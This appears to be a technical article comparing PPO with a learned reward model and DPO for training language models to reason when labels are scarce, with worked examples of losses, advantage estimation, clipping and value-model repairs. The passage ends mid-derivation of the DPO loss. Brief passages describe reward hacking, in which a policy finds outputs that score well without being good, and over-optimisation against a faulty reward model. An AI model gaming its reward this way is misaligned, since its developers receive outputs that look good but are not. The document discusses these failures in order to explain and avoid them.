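# PPO with a learned reward model versus DPO for training language models to reason when labels are scarce

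## Labels, reward models and the two training methods

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) train a large language model on judgements of which outputs are better. PPO is a general reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017 that chatbot developers later adopted to fit their models to human preferences. DPO appeared in 2023 as a simpler way to do this. Researchers have since applied both to mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, where the output is a worked solution and "better" usually means "correct". Both methods depend on labels, which are outside records of which solutions are good. Labels cost money because someone has to write the answer key or read the solutions. Which method works better with few labels depends a good deal on the kind of label that is missing.

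### A language model as a policy

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a problem $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole solution $y$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy is the model being trained, and training moves probability from some solutions to others. A rollout is a complete solution that the policy produces during training.

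Before PPO or DPO, developers usually run supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example solutions. Zeng, Viano and colleagues observe in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) that models trained with SFT alone generally do worse than models that go on to learn from a reward, and that example responses typically cost more to collect than preferences. Developers also freeze a copy of the SFT model, called the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and measure how far the policy drifts from it.

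### The goal that PPO and DPO share

Both methods, in their standard form, aim at the same objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward $r(x,y)$ over problems from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and the policy's own solutions to them. The second is the KL penalty, which is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence multiplied by $\beta$. The divergence is the average, over solutions sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference policy's. It is zero when the two policies assign the same probabilities. If training doubles the probability of a solution, the log-ratio is about 0.69, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty subtracts about 0.07 from that solution's reward.

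*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near solutions like those the learned reward was fitted to, because the reward is accurate only for those. It also preserves variety, because a policy trained only to maximise reward would settle on a single high-scoring answer.

The reward itself has to come from somewhere, and people are poor at giving solutions consistent numerical scores. They find it easier to say which of two is better. The Bradley-Terry model turns such comparisons into scores by assuming that the probability of solution A beating solution B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

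$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. The response with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the difference is 1, and a 95% chance if it is 3. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can't determine absolute scores.

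The model only approximates how people choose. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that human preferences can run in circles (A over B, B over C, C over A) and that annotators disagree. Labels based on mathematical correctness avoid most of these problems but don't fit the model in another way. A right solution should beat a wrong one every time, but no finite difference in reward gives a probability of 1. Fitting the model to such pairs therefore tends to keep pushing the two scores apart as long as training continues.

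The version of PPO built on human judgements starts with a reward model. Developers take the SFT model, add an output layer that gives a single number, and train this network until its scores fit the annotators' comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. The policy then repeatedly writes solutions, the reward model scores them, and PPO shifts the policy in small, capped steps towards solutions that scored above expectation. Another network, the value model, provides this expectation by predicting the final reward from a partial solution. The problems used in these steps need no labels of their own. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* that once a reward model exists, training can continue without any example responses.

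DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. It trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, raising the probability of each preferred solution relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference policy. The policy itself provides an implicit reward for a solution, equal to $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign to it. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising text and holding a dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. None of those is a reasoning task, so the result may not carry over to mathematics or code.

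### Kinds of label, and what each one covers

Four kinds of label recur in work on reasoning.

| Label | What it records | What it can grade |
|---|---|---|
| Answer label | The correct final answer to a problem, or a test suite for a program | Any number of solutions to that problem |
| Preference pair | Which of two solutions is better | Those two solutions |
| Judged single solution | Whether one solution is good or bad | That solution |
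| Step label | Whether one step inside a solution is correct | That step |

Work on mathematics usually uses answer labels because the standard datasets supply them. GSM8K, from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe et al., 2021), holds 8,500 grade-school word problems, of which 7,500 are for training. MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), holds 12,500 harder problems from high-school competitions, with final answers in a form that a program can match exactly. GSM8K is no longer useful for comparing strong models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the largest DeepSeek-V4 base model scores 92.6% on GSM8K and 64.5% on MATH before any SFT or reinforcement learning. For code, and often for mathematics, researchers report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled solutions is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models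 Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the usual estimate, $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, where $c$ of $n$ samples are correct.

Preference pairs and single solutions marked good or bad both require a judge, human or otherwise, to examine the solutions themselves. DPO and the Bradley-Terry reward model use pairs. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), a method related to DPO, uses single marked solutions, as Raheja and Pochhi explain, so a developer who has these does not need to arrange them in pairs.

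Step labels are the most detailed and the most expensive. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI researchers had people label 800,000 steps across 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems, or about 11 steps per solution. They used these labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step. Labelling was so expensive that they could not test their data-collection choices at full scale. By contrast, Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K training problem and marked each solution by its final answer. This gave them 750,000 graded solutions from 7,500 answer labels, which is ten times as many solutions as in the OpenAI step dataset, from about a hundredth as many labels.

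Final-answer labels are cheaper than step labels but hold less information. They do not show where a solution went wrong, and Cobbe and colleagues warn that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and still count as correct. Developers can recover some of the missing detail with more computation. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the common method, which is to stop a solution after a given step, let the model finish it several times, and use the share of completions that reach the known answer to estimate whether the step was sound. Developers can then use these estimates in place of step labels, with some error.

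### The same 500 problems, counted two ways

Suppose a developer has 500 mathematics problems with known answers. The policy generates 32 solutions to each, the group size reported in *GLM-5* (2026), and a program grades these 16,000 solutions by comparing their final answers with the known ones. On the next pass, the updated policy generates 16,000 new solutions, which the program grades against the same 500 answers. After 20 passes, the developer has 320,000 graded solutions from the original 500 labels.

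Now suppose the 500 problems have no answer key, but annotators have compared one pair of solutions to each. These 500 preference pairs cover 1,000 solutions, and no one judges the new ones that the policy writes during training. PPO's reward model gives each new solution a score, which is an informed guess at its quality, while DPO keeps training on the original pairs.

DPO can use answer labels as well. If the policy writes eight solutions to a problem and three are right, pairing each right solution with each wrong one yields 15 preference pairs, and 500 problems with the same split yield 7,500. Preference pairs cannot be converted back into answer labels, because knowing that solution A is preferred to solution B does not reveal the correct answer, and both may be wrong.

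These totals somewhat overstate the advantage of answer labels. The 15 pairs share eight solutions, and all 320,000 rollouts are for the same 500 problems, so the extra grading adds no new kinds of problem. A problem that the policy always or never solves provides no contrast between right and wrong answers to learn from. Even so, training on a small set of problems can work surprisingly well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on one problem with a known answer did about as well as training on 7,500.

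"Labels are scarce" can therefore describe different situations. A developer in a specialised branch of engineering may have few problems with answers, because an expert has to work out each one, but can grade any number of solutions to those problems. Someone training a model to write proofs in ordinary prose may have plenty of problems but few judged solutions, because a competent reader has to judge each one. Step labels are usually scarce even where answer keys are plentiful, as on GSM8K. Developers can sample many solutions to each of the few problems with answers, use a reward model to extend a few judgements to new solutions, and estimate missing step labels from repeated completions. Where problems have no answers at all, they can use pseudo-labels, which a model produces itself, for instance by a vote among its own answers.

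Yu and colleagues count all of these as external scarcity, which they distinguish from internal scarcity, meaning too few rollouts or too little budget for exploration. A developer who relies on 500 answer labels trades some external scarcity for internal scarcity, because the labels are easy to reuse but every new solution takes computing time to generate.

### Learned reward model or verifier

The reward in the shared objective can also come from a verifier, a fixed program that checks a solution against an answer label by comparing final answers or running tests. (Cobbe and colleagues used "verifier" for a trained network that would now be called a reward model.) A verifier needs no training and no human judgements beyond the answer label. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) follows the usual terminology, in which reinforcement learning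 from human feedback (RLHF) uses a learned reward model and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces it with a deterministic checker.

PPO can use either a learned reward model or a verifier, and many published comparisons of PPO and DPO on reasoning tasks give it a verifier. The reward is then about as accurate as the answer key, and it stays accurate when the policy starts writing new kinds of solutions. A reward model fitted to a few hundred judgements may not be as accurate, or may not stay accurate on new solutions. A win for PPO with a verifier is therefore good evidence for sampling and checking new solutions, but weak evidence for PPO with a learned reward model.

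Verifiers make mistakes. Besides the lucky answers that Cobbe and colleagues describe, a thin test suite passes faulty programs, and *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) stresses that such checks depend heavily on the quality of the tests. A verifier that is too strict can also hurt training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), models of under a billion parameters learned to answer open-ended factual questions under three different rewards. Rewarding only exact matches gave the worst results in all three repeated runs, even when success was measured by exact matches. Partial credit for overlapping words did better.

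Most work with verifiers now uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a descendant of PPO that drops the value model. GRPO samples a group of solutions to one problem and compares each reward with the group's average, usually dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are right, with rewards of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the average is 0.25. The right solutions then get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58, so the policy shifts toward the right ones. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem on that pass. Zeng and colleagues describe GRPO as needing no estimated reward model, which is a little misleading, since their outline of the algorithm includes one as an input. GRPO still needs a reward, and a learned reward model can supply it.

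### What developers use in 2026

Developers of large open models mostly train reasoning with GRPO or a close variant and check answers wherever they can. *DeepSeek-V4* uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model, uses verifiable rewards to avoid a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". Both it and *GLM-5* leave out the KL penalty. Both also use language models to judge some answers, so the distinction between verifier and learned scorer is less clear in practice than the terms suggest.

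The preference for checking comes from an older worry about reward hacking, in which a policy finds outputs that score well without being good. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model from January 2025, avoided neural reward models for this reason. They tried process reward models but gave them up, partly because of reward hacking and partly because it is hard to define a step or judge whether one is correct.

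Learned reward models are still used where no program can check the result. *GLM-5* combined them with fixed rules for general conversation and writing. *DeepSeek-V4* replaced reward models that output a single number with a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about a response against a written rubric before grading it, and reported that this took only a small set of human annotations. DPO is now used mainly as a middle stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) trained a fully open American model with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and found that the last stage improved the model more after DPO than directly after SFT.

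## How PPO trains a model against a learned reward model

The developer first fits the reward model to the labels, then freezes it and runs PPO, which repeatedly samples solutions from the policy, scores them with the reward model and updates the policy. The PPO stage doesn't use the labels, so the policy learns about good and bad solutions only from the reward model's scores.

### Fitting the reward model

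The reward model $r_\psi(x,y)$ reads a problem $x$ and a complete solution $y$ and returns one number. The symbol $\psi$ stands for its trainable weights. When the labels are preference pairs, developers look for the weights that minimise a pairwise loss, given here as in Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\psi(x,y_c) - r_\psi(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

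Here $y_c$ is the solution the annotator chose, $y_r$ is the rejected one, $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the expectation is an average over the labelled pairs. Suppose the reward model scores the chosen solution 1.2 and the rejected one −0.3. The difference of 1.5 gives a preference probability of 0.82, so the loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20. If the annotator had preferred the other solution, the loss with the same scores would be 1.70.

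When the labels instead mark single solutions as correct or incorrect, developers can use the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y,\,z)}\Big[z \log \sigma\big(r_\psi(x,y)\big) + (1-z)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_\psi(x,y))\big)\Big]$$

The label $z$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, and $\sigma(r_\psi)$ is now the predicted probability that the solution is correct. A score of 1.2 gives a probability of 77%, and the loss is 0.26 if the solution is correct. A score of −0.3 gives a probability of 43%, and the loss is 0.55 if the solution is wrong.

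With the cross-entropy loss, a score of zero means an even chance of being correct on any problem. The pairwise loss only compares solutions to the same problem, so 1.2 may be a poor score on one problem and an excellent one on another. PPO can still use these scores because the value model learns to predict the expected score on each problem, and PPO subtracts that prediction.

A better reward model can substantially improve a policy's performance on mathematics, but it is hard to tell in advance which reward model is better. Ivison and colleagues fitted four reward models and used each to train the same 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one fitted to the same preference pairs raised the policy's GSM8K accuracy from 53.0% to 58.0%. Adding several other preference datasets, one of them mathematical, to the smaller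 reward model's training data raised its score on a reward-model benchmark from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy's GSM8K accuracy fell slightly, from 53.0% to 51.0%.

### Sampling, scoring and the KL penalty

At the start of a cycle, the policy samples one or more rollouts for each problem in a batch, and the reward model scores each finished rollout. That score belongs to the last token, and no other token gets one. PPO then subtracts a KL penalty at every token, in the form that Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, describes:

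$$r_t = \mathbb{1}[t = T]\; r_\psi(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

In this formula, $a_t$ is the $t$-th token of the solution, $s_t$ is the problem together with all tokens before $a_t$, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the solution. $\mathbb{1}[t=T]$ equals 1 at the last token and 0 everywhere else.

The token penalties add up to $\beta$ times the log-ratio for the whole solution. If the reward model scores a rollout at 1.2, the log-ratio is 4 and $\beta$ is 0.05, the final reward is 1.2 − 0.05 × 4 = 1.0. This penalty is mild, given that a log-ratio of 4 means the policy is now about 55 times as likely as the reference policy to write this solution. Some implementations put the penalty in the training loss instead of the reward.

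### Estimating the advantage of each token

A reward of 1.0 is good news on a hard problem and bad news on an easy one. PPO therefore needs to know how much better things went than expected, and it needs to know this for each token. The value model $V(s_t)$, which researchers often call the critic, predicts the reward still to come from a partial solution. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) combines these predictions with the rewards:

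$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

$\delta_t$ measures how much the estimated total reward changed when the policy wrote token $t$. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ adds up $\delta_t$ and the changes at later tokens, giving less weight to those further away. The discount factor $\gamma$ can make later rewards count for less, but developers of language models normally set it to 1, which removes the effect. $\lambda$, which is between 0 and 1, controls how much PPO relies on the value model. $V$ is zero after the last token.

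Suppose a three-token solution earns 1.0 after the KL penalty, which for simplicity is applied entirely at the last token. The value model predicts 0.4 before the first token, 0.7 before the second and 0.5 before the third. The successive changes, ending at the reward, are +0.3, −0.2 and +0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, the first token's advantage is their sum, 0.6, which equals the final reward minus the initial prediction. With $\lambda = 0$, it is 0.3, and the final reward does not directly affect it. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a common setting, it is about 0.56.

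A high $\lambda$ makes a token's estimate noisy, because the final reward also depends on everything the policy wrote after that token. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces the noise but lets the value model's errors bias the estimate.

### The clipped update

PPO now raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative ones. To avoid moving too far on one batch, it maximises a clipped objective:

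$$\mathcal{J}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

$\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the rollouts at the start of the cycle. The ratio $\rho_t$ therefore starts at 1 and moves away from 1 as PPO takes several steps on the same batch. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of that range.

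Suppose the first token, with its advantage of 0.6, has reached a ratio of 1.3, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. The unclipped term is 1.3 × 0.6 = 0.78, and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72. PPO uses the smaller value, 0.72. Making the token still more likely would not change this value, so the token stops contributing to the update.

When the advantage is negative, the incentive to make the token less likely disappears once the ratio falls below 0.8. If the policy has made such a token more likely, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and PPO can still correct the mistake. Clipping only removes the incentive to move the ratio further. Updates for other tokens can still carry it past the limit, so clipping doesn't strictly confine the policy, as Lian warns. Clipping applies within a single cycle, while the KL penalty discourages total drift from the reference policy over the whole run.

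Finally, PPO refits the value model to what happened:

$$\mathcal{L}_V(\phi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[(V_\phi(s_t) - G_t)^2\big]$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the value model's weights and $G_t$ is the total reward from token $t$ onwards. In the example, $G_t$ is 1.0 at all three tokens, so the predictions of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5 move towards 1.0. The advantage will then be smaller the next time the policy does equally well on a similar problem.

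### Where the labels enter

| Step | What it uses | New labels needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the reward model | Judged pairs, or solutions marked correct or incorrect | Yes |
| Sample rollouts | Problems and the policy | No |
| Score rollouts | The frozen reward model | No |
| Subtract the KL penalty | The reference policy | No |
| Estimate advantages and update the policy | The value model | No |
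| Refit the value model | The rewards just computed | No |

A developer with 500 judged pairs and 50,000 problems without answer labels can run PPO on all 50,000 problems. Ivison and colleagues found that choosing unlabelled problems similar to those in the test could improve results on mathematics but did little for overall performance. Replacing the reward model with a verifier removes the first row of the table, but every training problem then needs an answer label.

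The later steps cannot correct errors in the reward model. If it scores a certain kind of faulty solution too highly, PPO makes such solutions more likely and the value model learns to predict a high reward for them. This can lead to over-optimisation.

Most of the research on PPO for long reasoning uses a verifier. Its findings about the value model should largely carry over to a learned reward, because the value model does the same job in both cases. The accuracy figures may not, since they depend on how reliable the reward is.

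### One score for thousands of tokens

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens and receive one score at the end. PPO uses a value model to estimate how much each token contributed to that score, a problem called credit assignment. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratio, clipping and KL penalty, but gives every token in a solution the same advantage. PPO's token-by-token advantages improve on this only if the value model can distinguish promising partial solutions from unpromising ones.

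Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, found good evidence that PPO's value model could not accurately predict how likely a partial solution was to reach the correct answer. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. To find the true value of a partial solution, they had the policy complete it 256 times and took the share of correct answers. The value model's prediction was seldom within 0.05 of this share early in training, and only about 65% of predictions were that close by the end. They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the value model scored the best one highest. For most of training, it did little better than chance. Its errors were larger towards the end of a solution, where the text was less like its training data.

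Explained variance, the usual check on a value model, had not revealed this weakness. It measures how much of the difference between rewards the predictions account for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9, which is normally a sign of a well-trained value model. A plausible reason is that a value model can score well by telling easy problems from hard ones, while comparing next steps requires it to detect smaller differences within one problem.

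The paper's method, VinePPO, drops the value model. Instead, the policy completes the solution nine more times from each step of a rollout, and the average reward of these completions serves as the value. VinePPO gave higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and a variant of DPO on both MATH and GSM8K, for models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. The VinePPO and PPO runs differed only in how they estimated values, so the comparison is strong evidence that poor value predictions limited PPO's accuracy. The method suited these experiments, where solutions were at most 1,024 tokens long, but the extra completions take much more compute when solutions are ten times as long.

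### Repairing the value model

PPO failed more dramatically on longer solutions. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on competition mathematics. A verifier gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Under ordinary PPO, the solutions soon became much shorter and accuracy fell. The verifier did not reward short solutions, so the fault had to lie in the advantages. Yuan and colleagues traced it to two common settings.

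One was starting the value model from a trained reward model. A reward model learns to score finished solutions and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. As a value model, it therefore predicts a low reward near the start of a solution and a higher one as the text approaches completion. Each $\delta_t$ then tends to be positive whatever the policy writes. These errors add up, so early tokens get the most undeserved credit, and the policy responds by writing shorter solutions. Developers who train with a learned reward model are especially likely to have this problem, because they already have a reward model to start from.

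The other was $\lambda = 0.95$, which gives the final reward a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, at a token 100 places earlier. In a solution of several thousand tokens, most tokens get almost nothing from it directly. If the value model's training targets use the same setting, the value model mostly learns from its own predictions at later tokens, including their errors.

Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO (value-calibrated PPO), addresses both problems. Before PPO begins, the developer freezes the policy, samples solutions from it and trains the value model on their final rewards. During PPO, the value model continues to train with $\lambda = 1$, while the policy uses a lower $\lambda$ to limit noise. With solutions of up to 8,000 tokens, accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) was 5.6% with ordinary PPO and 41.9% with VC-PPO. The paper's introduction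 reports a larger gain, from 5.6% to 49.0%, but the first figure comes from a run at 8,000 tokens and the second from one at 16,000. Neither change requires more labels, since a learned reward model could score the extra solutions.

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) built on this, again using a verifier and the same model family. It adjusted the policy's $\lambda$ to the length $l$ of each solution, using $\lambda = 1 - 1/(0.05\,l)$, which gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The final reward then has a substantial direct effect on roughly the last 5% of the solution, compared with about the last 20 tokens at $\lambda = 0.95$. The training signal for earlier tokens still depends mainly on the value model.

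Four further changes included a wider upper clip limit (0.28 instead of 0.2), 16 rollouts per problem instead of one, and an extra loss that imitates correct rollouts. The full method scored 60 on AIME 2024, against 5 for ordinary PPO. Removing one change at a time showed that the value model mattered most. The score fell to 11 without value pretraining, 33 without separate $\lambda$ settings, and 45 without the length adjustment. Removing any one of the other four changes left it between 46 and 55.

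Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, cast doubt on the need for most of this. They trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model using plain PPO with $\lambda = \gamma = 1$, no KL penalty and a verifier that gave a reward of 1 or 0. The model scored 48.1 on AIME 2024, and training did not collapse. Several of their choices avoid the problems that Yuan and colleagues describe. They initialized the value model from the base model with a new output layer, rather than from a reward model, and $\lambda = 1$ passes the final reward to every token undiminished. They also sampled 64 solutions per problem and updated the policy only once per batch, which probably helped control the noise.

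Both groups trained the value model on the full final reward, but they disagree about which $\lambda$ to use for the policy. Yuan and colleagues found that setting it to 1 lowered AIME accuracy from 41.9% to 29.4%, while Hu and colleagues found that training was more stable at 1 than at 0.95. The batches differed enough that both findings could be right. Hu and colleagues also used about 129,000 problems with known answers, so their result doesn't show that plain PPO is equally stable when few answers are known.

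A value model doesn't have to be as large as the policy. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) paired a large policy with two small value models and averaged their predictions. Two copies of the same pretrained model made nearly identical predictions, so they trained each copy on a different half of the solutions to every problem. After training on 5,000 mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter policy did more than 6% better than with ordinary PPO, and policies of 8 and 14 billion parameters did about 3% better. The problems came from DeepMath-103K, a dataset with known answers, so the reward presumably came from a verifier.

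### PPO against GRPO

GRPO avoids all these difficulties by having no value model. Whether a repaired PPO does better is less clear than the individual papers suggest.

| Source | Model and test | Plain PPO | Repaired PPO | GRPO or variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, AIME, 8,000 tokens | 5.6 | 41.9 | 35.8 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2024, 16,000 tokens | – | 48.8 | 38.9 |
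| *VAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2024 | 5 | 60 | 50 (DAPO, earlier result) |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2024 | 48.1 | – | 47.0 (DeepSeek's result) |
| Xiong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of three tests | 52.5 | – | 56.3 |
| Xiong and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, average of three tests | 26.9 | – | 28.4 |

All of these results used a verifier. The last two rows come from *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which ran the methods on the same problems and tuned each one separately. GRPO beat PPO on both models. Plain Reinforce, a much older algorithm without a value model, scored 53.9 on Qwen, better than PPO, but did worse than PPO on Llama. PPO beat a version of DPO that repeatedly resamples its pairs, which averaged 48.8 on Qwen.

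Xiong and colleagues also found that most of GRPO's improvement over Reinforce came from ignoring problems on which every sampled solution was wrong. GRPO does this automatically because the advantages for such problems are all zero. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards made little difference. PPO doesn't have this filter, so part of its deficit may be unrelated to the quality of its value model.

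The results in favour of PPO should also be discounted somewhat. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, and Xiong and colleagues left it out because the results were too noisy. The comparison between VAPO and DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, uses a new run for VAPO but an earlier published score for DAPO. VAPO also has an extra loss that trains it to imitate correct rollouts, which DAPO does not. Without that loss, VAPO scored 54, which cut its lead over DAPO by more than half. Yuan and colleagues' comparison is more convincing because they ran GRPO themselves in the same setting. Their method, VC-PPO, led by ten points on AIME but was about level with GRPO on other tests at the same length, scoring 48.8 against 49.4 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 12.8 against 12.6 on programming problems from Codeforces.

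GRPO looks like the safer choice for solutions of a few thousand tokens, and a carefully repaired PPO has some advantage on longer mathematical ones. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It describes methods without a value model as the default for language models, partly because they need much less memory, but finds clear benefits from a learned value model when reasoning chains are long.

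### Value models in 2026

Work on value models picked up again in 2026, and some of it explains the earlier failures better. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) describes "value flattening", in which the predictions hardly change over the course of a solution even though the true chance of success rises and falls. Its analysis points to the training loss as one cause. When the only reward comes at the end, every token in a solution has the same target $R$. The average squared error over the tokens then splits into two parts:

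$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V(s_t) - R\big)^2 = \big(\bar{V} - R\big)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V(s_t) - \bar{V}\big)^2$$

Here $\bar{V}$ is the average prediction over the solution, and the last term is the variance of the predictions within that solution, so any variation adds to the loss on that rollout. With unlimited rollouts, the best predictions would still follow the true values, because the same partial solution would sometimes lead to success and sometimes to failure. But when rollouts are limited, predictions that barely change within a solution can fit the data easily. This may be why Kazemnejad and colleagues saw good overall predictions but poor rankings of next steps.

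*TPPO* (2026), which also works with verifiable rewards, gives examples in which the value model predicted a rise in the chance of success when it fell, or the reverse. Training the value model to follow these changes gave better results than PPO in mathematics, scientific coding and Countdown, a number puzzle. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) uses more computation, because its value model writes out its reasoning about a partial solution before giving a number. When trained with rewards for the final outcome, this method kept improving on mathematics after the alternatives had levelled off.

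Value models have also returned in very large training runs. *S3AC* (2026) tested a method with a better-prepared value model at up to 397 billion parameters. The method uses value estimates and past pass rates to select problems of suitable difficulty. The paper also cites recent work that applies PPO to large models with a single rollout per problem. GRPO can't work with a single rollout because it needs a group of rollouts to compare.

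*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) comes closest to training without labels. It first ran ordinary PPO on mathematics with a verifier, then froze the value model and continued training the policy with the value model's predictions as the only reward. This second stage used no answer labels, so the frozen value model acted as a learned reward model. When the reward was the raw prediction, the policy's accuracy rose above that of PPO with a verifier and then fell back. When the predictions were converted to pass or fail, its accuracy matched that of PPO with a verifier, for solutions of up to 5,120 tokens. However, the value model had already learned from a full run with answer labels, and a reward model fitted to a few hundred judgements would have much less data to learn from.

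## How DPO trains directly on pairs of solutions

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the objective it shares with PPO. They expressed the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, so fitting the reward to the labelled pairs also trains the policy.

### From the shared objective to a loss on pairs

For a single problem $x$, the objective can take a simpler form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\Big] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

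$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The first step moves the reward inside the logarithm. The second divides by $Z(x)$, the partition function, so that the probabilities in $\pi^*$ sum to 1. Because $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions match, the best policy is $\pi^*$.

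The optimal policy multiplies each solution's probability under the reference policy by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the solution's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If right solutions get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of a right solution rise by a factor of about 22,000. A problem that the reference policy solves 1% of the time is then solved 99.6% of the time by the optimal policy.

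No one can compute this optimum directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible solution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{1000}$ different texts of 200 tokens. PPO approaches the optimum by sampling. DPO instead solves the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is still unknown, but it is the same for every solution to a given problem. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels when both solutions in a pair answer the same problem. Putting the policy in training, $\pi$, in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

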